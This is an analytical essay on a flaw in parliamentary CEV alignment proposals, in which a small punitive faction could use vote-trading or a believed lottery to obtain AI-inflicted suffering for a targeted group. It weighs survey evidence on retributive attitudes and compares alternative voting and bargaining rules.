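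This version works even if the fanatics are not easy to satisfy. Before the deal, they expected a 1% chance of hurting all the heretics. Now they expect a 50.5% chance of hurting half of them, which is worth about 25 times as much if they value harm in proportion to its amount. They would still gain if the limits reduced each victim's suffering to a twentieth of the maximum. The fanatics could even be exact spoilants, who want to minimise the total welfare of all heretics, because one group of heretics gains at the expense of the other.

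### A targeted group without delegates

Cederborg's heretics have delegates and bargain about their own suffering, whereas in the opening case the targeted group may have no delegates, and the other ninety delegates bargain about what happens to someone else.

Suppose the punitive 1% would use all the world's resources to inflict 1,000 units of suffering on such a group, leaving nothing for anyone else. The other delegates value their own good future at 1 and count each unit of the group's suffering as a loss of w. Their fallback is worth 0.99 − 10w. A good future in which the AI also inflicts an amount s of suffering on the group is worth 1 − ws, so they accept it as long as

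s ≤ 10 + 0.01/w

| How much the others mind each unit of the group's suffering (w) | Most suffering they would accept for the group |
|---|---|
| 1 (as much as their own) | 10.01 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 110 |

A faction that values harm in proportion to its amount still demands at least 10. The others have a 1% chance of losing their own future, which they can remove by agreeing to let another group suffer. If they mind that group's suffering as much as their own, there is hardly any room for a deal, but the room grows as they care less.

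The calculation assumes that the faction's first choice would also leave the other delegates worse off. If the faction wanted to hurt only the targeted group and would otherwise leave everyone's future alone, the others would accept at most 10, whatever the value of w. A faction that valued harm in proportion to its amount would then gain nothing from a deal. A bargain within the motion is therefore more likely if the faction would spend everything on punishment, or would also wreck the lives of people it has no particular wish to hurt.

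### Why the cap on votes does not help

When factions trade votes across motions, the cap on total votes limits a small faction somewhat, because it runs out of votes to sell. That limit doesn't apply within a single vote, because the faction still has its 1% of the votes at the end, when it votes for the compromise along with everyone else.

The cap keeps the faction's believed chance of winning at 1%, but it doesn't limit how much harm the others would accept to remove that chance. If they valued hell at −10,000 instead of −1,000, they would accept a harm of up to 100.01 instead of 10.01. An AI that could devise worse things to do to people would therefore increase the faction's leverage even if the faction gained no votes.

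The earlier example of fanaticism under expected choiceworthiness also gave −9.01. The parliament was supposed to prevent such results by not comparing one theory's units with another's, but the calculation for a single vote needs no such comparison, since every figure in it belongs to the other 99%. Each of their delegates weighs a small chance of a huge loss on his own scale and decides that he must give way, so a small probability still dominates the decision through the majority's own expected-value reasoning.

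Delegates who reasoned differently might refuse the deal. A deontologist's delegate, for instance, might refuse to vote for torture whatever the alternative. Those who refused would vote for the good future, and the punishment would fail if they made up more than half of all delegates. But they would believe that refusing left a 1% chance of hell in place.

### Objections to the thought experiment

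Some commenters suspected that the whole problem came from putting no limit on how bad things can be for a person. With a limit, the lesser punishment might already be close to the maximum, and the heretics would gain little by accepting it. Cederborg agreed that they would then not accept, but he thinks this is an unreasonable way to represent human values, because an AI free to use all its ingenuity would find something far worse than any heretic can comprehend. He compares it to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which is limited to strategies a human could understand, and says he would bet against the limited one even if it started with many more tanks.

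He is probably right that the heretics would fear the unrestricted AI more, though his comparison does not show how much more. But limiting how bad hell can be would not remove the problem. The examples above with a hell of −1,000 already have a limit, and the others in them still accept a harm ten times as large as the whole value of a good future. A limit protects people only if it is low enough for the size of the faction. With a faction of 1%, it would have to be below 99 times the value of heaven to stop the others from preferring to give up everything.

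Cederborg also rejected a comparison with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises you something so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your money. He said that philosophers don't usually apply the term to probabilities like one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and that by "tiny" he had not meant a negligible number of fanatics. That answers the comparison, but the argument that fanatics are dangerous then depends on there being quite a lot of them. With one fanatic in ten million, the others would concede everything only if hell were nearly ten million times as bad as heaven is good.

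Another commenter, though not overwhelmingly confident, doubted that future minds would be so much more capable of suffering than of happiness. Evolution may have made us that way, but minds designed for welfare might have roughly equal capacities for both. H would then be about 1, and a faction with 1% of the delegates could get at most about 2% of the future. Equal capacities in future minds would do little to protect people who bargain with the minds they have now, and an AI punishing someone could design new minds for suffering, as it does in Cederborg's example.

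Fanatics already tolerate trade that benefits heretics as well as themselves, as one commenter observed, and perhaps many would tolerate an AI that did the same instead of insisting on punishment. They might still want something in return. Those who would accept something harmless fall under Yudkowsky's version, in which the others may have to give up a large part of the future. But a fanatic who believes that the AI itself would be wicked if it spared heretics has a reason to object to it that he doesn't have for objecting to ordinary trade.

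The most practical objection is that real people accept a deal only if it is better than what they could get without one, and a powerful majority can usually do without the agreement of 1% of the population. The majority might suppress the fanatics, or exclude them and negotiate with everyone else. Cederborg agreed that governments would be unlikely to choose parliamentary CEV now that people know of this flaw. He still worries about other proposals in which an AI acts on wishes about a person without giving that person meaningful influence over those wishes. His remedy would restrict which of those wishes count.

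The fanatics could carry out the maximum punishment in an ordinary dispute only if they were strong enough to impose it. They don't need that strength in the parliament, because its designer has told everyone else to bargain as though 1% of the votes gave the fanatics a 1% chance of ruling the world.

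## Estimating how many people would vote to punish and how firmly

To apply these calculations to a real population, a designer has to know how many people want others to suffer, what they would give up for it, what they would settle for, and whether they would still want it after the reflection that CEV involves. Some evidence exists on the first question, but much less on the others.

### A survey in six countries

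The most direct figures come from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus posted on the EA Forum in February 2026. He and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but kept only 1,084 of them, about 35%. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, give a valid age and say that they had answered honestly. The researchers also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and they excluded anyone whose two answers totaled more than 110%.

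The respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, where 5 or more counted as agreement. The first was that, if hell does not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

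Agreeing with a statement like this has no consequences for the respondent, so Althaus and his co-authors focused on people who also answered two other questions consistently, choosing "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain and saying that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

| Agreed, and gave both matching answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
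|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion doesn't obviously explain the pattern. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet China is in the higher group and Pakistan in the lower one. Wanting to create hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that some texts or traditions should never be doubted (0.32).

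Without the two extra conditions, 18–20% of respondents in the US and UK and 51–57% in the other four countries supported creating hell. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. More than half of the Pakistanis who wanted an eternal hell therefore thought that less than 1% of humanity belonged in it. Some of them probably answered carelessly. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent, in which case they would not belong to a punitive faction, because an AI that could prevent crime in some gentler way would give them what they want.

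Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge other weaknesses. People who are paid per survey read quickly, and some may have taken the question to be "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Professional translators worked on the wording, but its meaning may still have shifted between languages. The samples also don't represent their countries. In the American sample from one recruitment website, 39% were atheists or agnostics. A sample from another site had about 14%, which is much closer to the national figure. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents met the conditions for inclusion, and even their answers were often inconsistent. Countries contributed about 180 people on average, so sampling error alone could move a figure of 12% by nearly 5 points in either direction.

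Results were similar but somewhat less retributive in a stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language and had written serious answers to open questions. The survey is good evidence that more than one in ten million people endorse eternal torment, but poor evidence that the share is 12% rather than, say, 3%.

### From agreeing with a statement to voting on it

Trading votes across motions requires delegates who would give up their votes on other matters, but nobody in the survey had to give up anything. Suppose 12 delegates in 100 would vote to punish a group that has no defenders, there are nine other motions, and votes trade one for one.

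| Share of the 12 who would give up all their other votes | Votes for punishment, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 23 |
| 1 in 3 | 48 |
| All | 100 |

The faction gets a majority only if more than 35% of those who would vote for punishment care about it enough to give up everything else. A designer can't learn from the survey which row applies. It would have been more useful to ask respondents how much of a rich and happy future they would personally give up to have hell built, since many who agreed with the statement might not give up a week of it.

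A faction also needs a target its members agree on, but each respondent could decide who was evil. Two respondents who both wanted to create hell may have considered each other evil. Althaus and his co-authors observe that fanatical movements tend to see one another as mortal enemies and so struggle to form coalitions. In a parliament, such groups would bid against each other.

A 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 39 countries provides some evidence about one shared target, the apostates in the opening example. Althaus and his co-authors calculate from it that around 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, though the survey did not include Saudi Arabia or Iran. That is a minority of the world's two billion Muslims but more than 4% of humanity. But someone can support executing apostates without wanting to torment them or caring more about their execution than about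 his family's income.

The essay also estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics of some kind, which is a much broader group. This estimate rests mainly on how many people tell pollsters they support violence for a religious, nationalist or communist cause. Using it as the size of a punitive faction would be a mistake, because most people who support violence for a cause presumably want the cause to win and would be content if it won without anyone suffering.

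In a single vote, members of a faction don't have to sacrifice anything. Their leverage depends on how much the other delegates fear them, and so on how many people each of them condemns. When asked what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of the respondents said 1% or more, and a quarter said 7% or more. Suppose that 12% of delegates would each condemn 7% of humanity, and that their choices have nothing to do with one another. Under the lottery that the delegates believe in, an ordinary person then faces a chance of

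0.12 × 0.07 = 0.0084

or slightly less than the 1% in Cederborg's example. He would give up everything to escape it only if hell were at least 118 times as bad as heaven is good. In practice the choices would overlap. People whom several large creeds condemn would face a much higher chance, and most others would have little to fear for themselves. The frightened would then bargain alongside a large number of delegates who were merely indifferent.

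The survey could also miss people who want to punish only a small group, and votes against small groups are the easiest to win. One percent of humanity is 80 million people, so a respondent who wanted only a few thousand people to suffer forever would not meet the third condition.

### Ordinary wishes for retribution

A milder wish to see wrongdoers suffer is normal. Althaus and his co-authors claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, and cite two peer-reviewed articles, by the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith (2006) and by Geoffrey Goodwin and Dena Gromet (2014). They add that these attitudes usually seem to have limits, in that most people want to punish a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent.

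That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which more than half of respondents condemned at least 80 million people to unbearable pain forever. The slider they answered on may explain the result. If it moved in whole percentages, someone thinking of a few dozen tyrants had to choose between 0% and 1%, and might well have chosen 1%. The limits may also be weaker than they look. Courts in many countries once had people burned alive or cut to pieces in public, in ways meant to prolong the agony.

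Ordinary retributivists probably wouldn't join a punitive faction, but they could make its task easier. Indifferent delegates who think a group deserves some suffering will mind less when someone proposes too much of it, and will trade their votes for less in return. A faction that targets murderers should therefore get votes more easily than one that targets apostates, even if nobody outside these factions would have proposed torturing either group.

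### People who refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to weigh it against other things. Someone who holds a shrine sacred won't sell it at any price and may be insulted by the offer. Althaus and his co-authors cite Philip Tetlock for this account, and Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges for evidence that sacred values are more common and more intense among extremists. They also cite a 2007 study by Ginges and colleagues for evidence that attempts to bargain over such values can easily backfire. The consequences can be violent, as in 1995, when Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, who had been willing to compromise over land that Amir believed God had promised to the Jews.

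In a separate comment, Althaus warned that fanatical disagreements may leave "no room for change, trade, or compromise", but this may not stop a punitive faction from gaining power by trading votes across motions. The research is about people who refuse to give up something sacred. If the faction holds punishment sacred, it can trade away its votes on resources, animals and other matters to get punishment without giving up anything sacred. People who are willing to die for a cause would presumably also give up votes on less important matters for it.

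The delegates on the other side of this trade might refuse it. An indifferent delegate who trades his vote on torture for a vote on resources is exchanging another person's safety for something he wants, which many people would consider unthinkable. If enough delegates hold it sacred that nobody should be tortured, the faction will find few willing to trade. How firm they would be is uncertain. Althaus and his co-authors note that governments which claim to hold human rights sacred still give them a finite, though very high, value when they negotiate over hostages.

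Sacred values could still restrain a fanatical faction in two ways. First, if its members hold many things sacred, they have fewer votes to trade away. The essay mentions a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia that banned even *The Smurfs*, and some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda. Delegates for such a group would have firm views on most motions about how other people live. Second, they might regard any deal with people they consider wicked as a betrayal, although fanatics have made such deals before, as when Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years.

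A bargain within a motion is different because the faction has to accept less punishment than it wants, and sacred values forbid that kind of concession. A faction that refuses gives up the chance of a compromise but keeps its votes, which the other delegates will fear as long as they believe a lottery will decide the outcome. Not every compromise would offend the faction, however. Many creeds welcome converts, so a fanatic may see a plan to spare heretics who convert as a victory.

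Not everyone who wants others to suffer is a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors think that sadists and other malevolent people are mostly self-centred and could be bought off more easily than fanatics. In the comments under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one author described "pure conquerors", who want an empire and don't hate anyone in particular, as open in principle to compromise. A parliament could probably satisfy many such people with resources, though it might take a lot of them.

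A perfect delegate, of the kind Cederborg assumes, might accept deals that the person it represents would refuse. A fanatic may turn down a deal because he doesn't trust the other side to keep it, or because his fellow believers would call him a traitor. Neither reason applies in an imaginary parliament, where deals are binding and no fellow believer is watching. If he cares about punishment more than everything else put together, his delegate should be eager to trade votes on other issues for it. But if he thinks bargaining with the wicked is wrong in itself, a faithful delegate would refuse even when a deal would bring more punishment.

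These refusals look alike from the outside, but researchers could tell some of them apart by making private, binding offers to people who hold sacred values and comparing their answers with those they give in public. Until someone does this, a designer should assume that delegates would refuse less often than the people they represent.

### Whether the wish survives reflection

Yudkowsky expects the reflection built into CEV to remove much of people's vengefulness. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. In another example, a man wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would notice how bitter he is toward people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

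Both examples are plausible, but neither involves someone who thinks that suffering is deserved. The argument about civilizations appeals to the consequences of revenge, and a retributivist can accept its claims about feuds and still want the guilty to suffer. It would also be less persuasive if a superintelligence kept the peace and revenge could not start feuds. A retributivist who saw the printout of his emotions might conclude that his anger was justified.

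Althaus and his co-authors doubt that reflection would cure fanatics. They think many fanatics most want to be proved right. A believer who thinks his scripture is perfect sees no room for improvement, and becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him more zealous instead of more humble. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of having people tortured and executed. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. They ask whether an AI acting in his interests would put him through this or change the world to fit his beliefs.

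This shows that the leader would resist learning the truth, but CEV depends on what he would want if he had already learned it. His reluctance matters only if the procedure lets him decide what to learn. If he wants unbelievers to suffer because he thinks God commands it, and there is no such God, then a version of him who knew this would no longer have that reason to want it. In a footnote, Althaus and his co-authors similarly suggest that some fanatics might even agree to a neutral procedure if someone told them that more knowledge could only vindicate them.

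The outcome may therefore depend on the order of the steps. A fanatic who first learned the facts might lose his wish to punish. If he first gained the power to change himself, he might remove his own doubts and pity, and then no fact would change his mind. Arbital's article concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that reflection would make everyone kind. He stipulates that the wishes of the would-be slave owners would survive any reasonable extrapolation. He was more hopeful in 2004, when he suggested that terrorists clever enough to build a safe superintelligence might also be humble enough to let it correct their morality. Althaus and his co-authors reply that terrorists who lack that humility could steal the technology.

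There is a little evidence on each side. The essay cites experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even strong belief. It also cites a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which about a fifth of participants leaned against the idea that people should take account of evidence against their beliefs. But the first result is about factual beliefs, and the second is about people's current attitudes toward evidence, before any reflection.

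The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky is a more telling example, though only one person. He opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, yet he is adamant that he would never want to act on it. Althaus and his co-authors attribute this to what he knows about the causes of human behaviour. If they are right, his knowledge stopped him from endorsing the wish without removing it. A delegate who represented his considered view would vote against the torture.

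Reflection could also make a faction more dangerous. A fanatic who refused to bargain with the wicked might decide, after thinking hard about it, that his refusal was only pride and had lost him most of the punishment he could have obtained. He would then enter the parliament with as much hatred as before, but willing to trade votes.

Nobody can observe a fully informed version of a person, but researchers could test whether reflection makes people more or less punitive. They could take people who met all three conditions in the survey, give them months of facts and arguments from both sides, and ask them again. They could also interview people who have left a punitive religion. If nearly all of them stopped wanting unbelievers to suffer when they stopped believing in God, the wish probably depended on that belief. If many now want believers to suffer instead, their wish to punish probably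 didn't depend on believing in God.

Reflection would remove the problem only if almost everyone who wants to punish changed their mind. Suppose that 12% of humanity now wants an eternal hell, and that nine in ten of them change their minds on reflection. The remaining 1.2% is still a larger faction than the one in Cederborg's example. For the faction to shrink to one person in ten million, all but about one in 1.2 million of those who want hell today would have to change their minds.

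## Changing the voting rule or the fallback outcome

A designer who can't count on reflection to remove the wish to punish could change the procedure instead. Most such changes replace either the lottery that the delegates believe in or the votes that they trade. A parliament in which ten of the 100 delegates want a group to suffer is a fair test, because a successful change has to stop the ten without making the parliament useless to the other ninety.

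### Open majority rule

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes wins. Cederborg's heretics accepted a guaranteed punishment only because they thought the fanatics' 1% of the votes gave them a 1% chance of imposing something far worse. If the heretics knew that 1% of the votes wins nothing, they would have no reason to concede. Nor would ninety delegates facing ten who want to punish them, provided the ninety vote together.

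When a motion has more than two options, a majority that opposes one of them may fail to block it. In an earlier example, 65 delegates opposed making the group suffer, but they split their votes between leaving it alone and restricting its freedom, so 35 votes were enough to win. A voting rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion prevents this, because it picks the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote (the Condorcet winner) whenever there is one. Making the group suffer would lose to either alternative by 65 to 35, so the parliament could not choose it.

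But no majority rule protects a group from a majority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case in which 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if a powerful AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that follows the Condorcet criterion would hurt the 49%, however little the 51% care. Letting people vote for lotteries as well as definite outcomes makes no difference, since the majority would choose a "lottery" that always gives it what it wants.

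Cederborg adds that this rarely matters in ordinary politics, because officials face checks and balances, and a majority that barely cares about persecuting people won't risk a civil war to do it. But a powerful AI could carry out the persecution at no risk to the majority.

The lottery would have stopped this majority. Suppose its members value a good future for everyone at 1, the same future with the 49% in agony at 1.01, and whatever the 49% would choose if they ignored the majority at 0. If the majority insists on the agony, its expected value is 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52. The majority therefore gives up the agony, because it can get 1 by doing so.

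The 51% case is extreme because its majority agrees about everything. If its members disagreed about the rest of the future, there might be no outcome that a majority preferred to all others, and the criterion would require nothing. But when the parliament votes on each motion separately, the punishment motion needs only its own majority. Ten committed punishers would need only 41 other delegates who slightly favored it.

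Trade across motions also remains possible wherever the faction's votes can change a result. If the other ninety agree, the faction's ten votes change nothing, and the deal in Case 1 falls through. In Case 3, however, the ninety form two blocs of 45 that disagree about nine other motions. If a coin toss settles ties, each bloc expects to win 4.5 of the nine. The faction can give bloc A its votes on all nine in return for A's votes on punishment. A then wins all nine by 55 to 45, and the punishment passes by the same margin.

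Bloc A gains 4.5 motions from this deal, so it benefits unless it cares more than 4.5 times as much about punishment as about another motion. When the delegates believed in the lottery and traded one for one, the blocs sold only if they cared less about punishment than about another motion. Even a faction with a single vote could get its punishment passed, because either bloc could add the punishment to its own plan and win with the faction's help. Open majority rule therefore makes ten punishers weaker against a united parliament and stronger in an evenly divided one. The blocs can protect themselves only by agreeing in advance to share the nine motions and leave the group alone.

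### A ban on deals

A ban on trading votes across motions closes the first route, because the ten punitive delegates then have only their own ten votes on punishment. Under any form of plurality voting, they lose if the other ninety vote together. Under a real lottery, they have a 10% chance of winning.

The ban also removes the benefits of compromise that the parliament was meant to provide. Jenny's two theories would go back to tossing a coin for each choice, with an expected score of 0 each instead of +9. Bostrom's utilitarian minority could no longer trade its influence over the egoist's evenings for a donation to existential-risk research, and the vegans in Arbital's example would lose to a majority that hardly cares. A designer could restore some of these benefits by letting each delegate choose how to divide a fixed stock of votes among the motions. But the ten punishers could then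 spend all their votes on punishment without needing a trading partner.

Banning trades has no effect on the second route, because Cederborg's heretics and fanatics vote only once and agree to vote for the same option. To prevent that, the designer would have to forbid every agreement about how to vote, including the harmless ones that lead Kira's delegates to the lentil curry. If the option with the most votes then won, the parliament would select whichever option had the most credence behind it, so Kira would order the linguine, as she would have under one of the older methods the parliament was supposed to improve on.

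### Bargaining without a vote

Another option is to replace the vote with a calculation of what the parties would agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do this with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the only solution that meets four conditions listed by Kaczmarek and colleagues. First, rescaling one party's utilities must not change the outcome. Second, no other available outcome may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Third, parties in identical positions must do equally well. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change the outcome.

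In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, the parties choose the outcome x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x to party i, dᵢ is the value of the fallback outcome to that party, and pᵢ is the party's weight. When the weights are unequal, this version drops the condition about identical positions. Because exponents add, a theory with a weight of 10% has the same effect as two identical copies with weights of 3% and 7%, so a faction can't gain by splitting itself up. A faction could gain this way under the equal weights that Kaczmarek and colleagues use.

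The result of bargaining depends heavily on the fallback, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining among theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks failed, and the designer has to choose. They suggest three options. The first is a lottery in which each party's favourite option has a chance equal to the party's weight. The second gives every party the worst outcome it could get from the available options. The third is an outcome from outside the negotiation, which might be that nothing happens.

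The earlier example of the 1% fanatics shows how much the choice matters. Everyone else values a good future at 1 and the fanatics' hell at −1,000. The compromise is a good future in which the AI also inflicts a harm of h on the others. The fanatics value this harm at the square root of h. A harm of 1 cancels the value of a good future. The table shows the harm the parties agree on.

| Fallback | Fanatics have 1% of the weight | Fanatics have 10% of the weight |
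|---|---|---|
| Lottery over first choices | 0.19 | 18 |
| Each side's worst outcome | 5 | 53 |
| Nothing happens | 0.005 | 0.05 |

With a weight of 10% and the lottery as the fallback, the others expect 0.9 − 100 = −99.1 if the talks fail, and the fanatics expect a tenth of √1,000, or about 3.16. The solution maximises

(100.1 − h)^0.9 × (√h − 3.16)^0.1

and the result is a harm of about 18, which leaves the others at −17. With equal weights it would be about 48.

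Dropping the vote but keeping the lottery as the fallback therefore doesn't help, because the others still make concessions to avoid a chance of hell. It can even make things worse if the fanatics would rather gamble on hell than compromise. Under the hidden plurality rule, such fanatics lose the vote and everyone gets the good future. Without a vote, the solution is the fallback itself, so the AI runs a lottery with a 10% chance of hell.

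### Doing nothing as the fallback

If nothing happens when the talks fail, the agreement doesn't depend on how bad hell is. The others compare every offer with 0, so they accept a harm of at most 1, and the agreed harm with the fanatics at 10% falls from 18 to about 0.05. The result still depends heavily on the weights, since with equal weights the agreed harm would be a third even if the fanatics were a tiny minority.

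The fallback also gives a veto to any party that would rather have nothing than a good future. The table assumes that fanatics don't mind a good future for heretics but would like some harm as well. Suppose instead that a good future in which nobody punishes the heretics is worth −0.5 to them. They will then reject any agreement with a harm below 0.25, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The solution gives a harm of 0.32 if they have 10% of the weight and 0.26 if they have 1%. The smaller faction gets almost as much harm because any party can block an agreement, whatever its weight.

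The more a faction hates to see its enemies do well, the more it can demand, until no bargain is possible. This happens when the fanatics value an unpunished future at −1 or less, and then nobody gets anything.

A targeted group that isn't a party to the talks has no veto of its own. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when a theory with very little weight would get its way outright. Their condition becomes simple if there are only two options, sparing the group or punishing it, and the faction thinks that sparing the group is no better than if nothing happened. The group then suffers for certain if

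(what the punishment costs the other parties) ÷ (what they gain from an agreement that spares the group) < p

where p is the faction's weight. Ten punitive delegates prevail if the group's safety accounts for less than a tenth of what the ninety hope to gain. A superintelligent AI might offer people very long and happy lives, and most of them probably don't value a stranger's safety at a tenth of that.

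"Nothing happens" can also mean very different things. If a government already flogs apostates, it will go on flogging them when the talks fail, so the faction can wait. If the alternative to an agreement is a dangerous AI built by someone else, the others would lose too much by refusing a deal. If they valued that prospect at −5, they would accept a harm of up to 6. Inaction works well as a fallback only if everyone the faction might hurt can tolerate it.

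Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of how it deals with risk. People who divide a donation between two causes usually don't think that tossing a coin for the whole sum would be just as good, but the Nash formula treats the two options as equal when every theory gives them the same expected value. It likewise treats a 10% chance of torture as no worse than a certain fine if all the parties are indifferent between them.

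### Dividing resources instead of votes

Kaczmarek and colleagues would give each theory a share of the person's resources instead of a share of the votes. In their "moral marketplace," each theory's representative owns a share equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately, and they make a contract only if both sides prefer it to spending separately. Someone with 60% credence that she should fund deworming pills and 40% that she should fund a soup kitchen therefore splits her donation 60/40.

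A contract helps when separate spending would be wasted. In one of their examples, Jane gives half her credence to a view on which it is good to create happy people and half to a view on which creating anyone is wrong. The first representative would fund a fertility programme, the second would fund contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both also see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories score her choice as

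10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception gives each theory 0. Spending it all on malaria nets gives each 3, so that is the contract they sign.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, argues that dividing resources also keeps fanaticism safely contained. In his example, a donor has almost no credence in a religion according to which a charity saves souls from eternal damnation. That religion therefore controls almost none of the money and can't take over the rest. This works because a donation to save souls doesn't damage anyone else's projects, whereas a punitive faction would spend its share on hurting people.

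Suppose the ten punitive delegates receive 10% of the resources, and each unit they spend on punishment does five times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. If everyone spends separately, the others end up with 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.9, so they have reason to offer the faction a larger share if it gives up punishment. If the faction values harmless uses of resources half as much as punishment, it will accept any share above 20%, and the others will offer up to 60%. The Nash solution with equal weights, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use, gives the faction 40%, whereas ten delegates who wanted their share for a harmless hobby would have kept 10%.

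Plant notes that a rich party may not bother to pay. If one side has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer side may prefer to put up with a little opposition. This is sensible if a pound spent on opposition undoes about a pound's worth of good, but may not be if a pound can cause a great deal of suffering.

Small groups are at particular risk because hurting them takes few resources. If it took 5% of all resources to torment a few thousand apostates for life, a faction with a 10% share would have twice what it needed. The lottery would have given the faction a 10% chance of tormenting them, but having its own budget makes the torment certain unless someone trades with the faction to prevent it or protects the apostates. The marketplace is inspired by real markets, but in real markets owning money doesn't entitle people to spend it on torture. A designer who added such a limit would be restricting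 which wishes count, and the protection would come from that restriction rather than from the division of resources.

Plant also considers whether the stronger side might overpower the weaker. He thinks this would be rare, because the weaker side could refuse to cooperate later. But if a parliament meets only once, to choose an AI that will decide everything else, the weaker side will have no later chance to refuse. The majority could then take the faction's share without fear of reprisals, which would bring back open majority rule and its dangers.

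Some decisions can't be split. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it, and you have 10% credence that you should push him. They suggest giving each theory lottery tickets in proportion to its credence, which would mean a 10% chance that you push George. One co-author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under the same rule, the ten punitive delegates would have a 10% chance of making the group suffer.

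Their alternative is to let the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, and then to choose the option the lottery would have been most likely to select. If the delegates make no deals, George is safe, and so is a group that only ten delegates want to punish. But this is very close to the hidden plurality rule. The heretics would again agree to a guaranteed punishment to escape a lottery that will never take place.

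Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection that the result depends on whether a person considers her choices separately or together. They propose that she consider together all the choices she can make now. Jenny can make both of her choices now, so her theories should bargain over both together. If a superintelligence could settle the whole future in one plan, the same principle would have its theories bargain over every motion together, which would give a punitive faction as much as possible to trade.

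### Allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off

Another repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for hell, so the heretics' delegates would have no reason to offer them concessions. If "nobody" includes people without delegates, the faction also can't trade votes to get a targeted group punished on another motion.

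*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* replies that no such outcome exists. With billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing. In the comments, Cederborg described a believer who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is wicked if it doesn't. The believer would rather have no AI than let a wicked one decide the fate of the world, and no amount of wealth would change his mind. Dave, a heretic, objects strongly to punishment. These two people are enough to rule out every option, because sparing Dave makes things worse for the believer and punishing Dave makes things worse for him.

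One commenter doubted that hatred had to be so absolute, and gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic can produce up to twenty cakes. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake for himself and torture for the heretics, and minds each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he is better off by 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic by 1. The arrangement is unfair, but everyone gains and nobody suffers.

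This works with one fanatic, but it fails if a second one counts the first as a heretic. Suppose the first receives a cakes, the second b, and everyone else e in total. The first fanatic gains a − b − e and the second gains b − a − e. These gains add up to −2e, so if anyone else gets even one cake, at least one of the fanatics is worse off. Earlier evidence suggested that fanatical movements often see one another as enemies, which makes it harder for them to form a coalition but easier to block everyone else.

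The commenter also thought that the believer might give up this view on reflection, and at first gave only a 20% chance that such people would rule out every improvement. Later he accepted the argument as Cederborg had stated it, and proposed a different baseline, in which the AI exists but takes no action, so that the believer could not object to its mere existence. Cederborg answered with a second believer, who doesn't consider an AI an agent if it never acts, and so objects only once it does something. The commenter found this second believer less convincing.

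He is less convincing, but the objection holds if even one such person exists among billions, and the example of the fanatics with the cakes shows that the same result can arise in other ways. Cederborg's claim is probably right if every wish counts in full. The restriction then works like the veto that came with inaction as the fallback, except that each person now has one. A single punisher who is not content with extra cake can stop the AI from helping anybody, even though ten who would be content with it do no damage.

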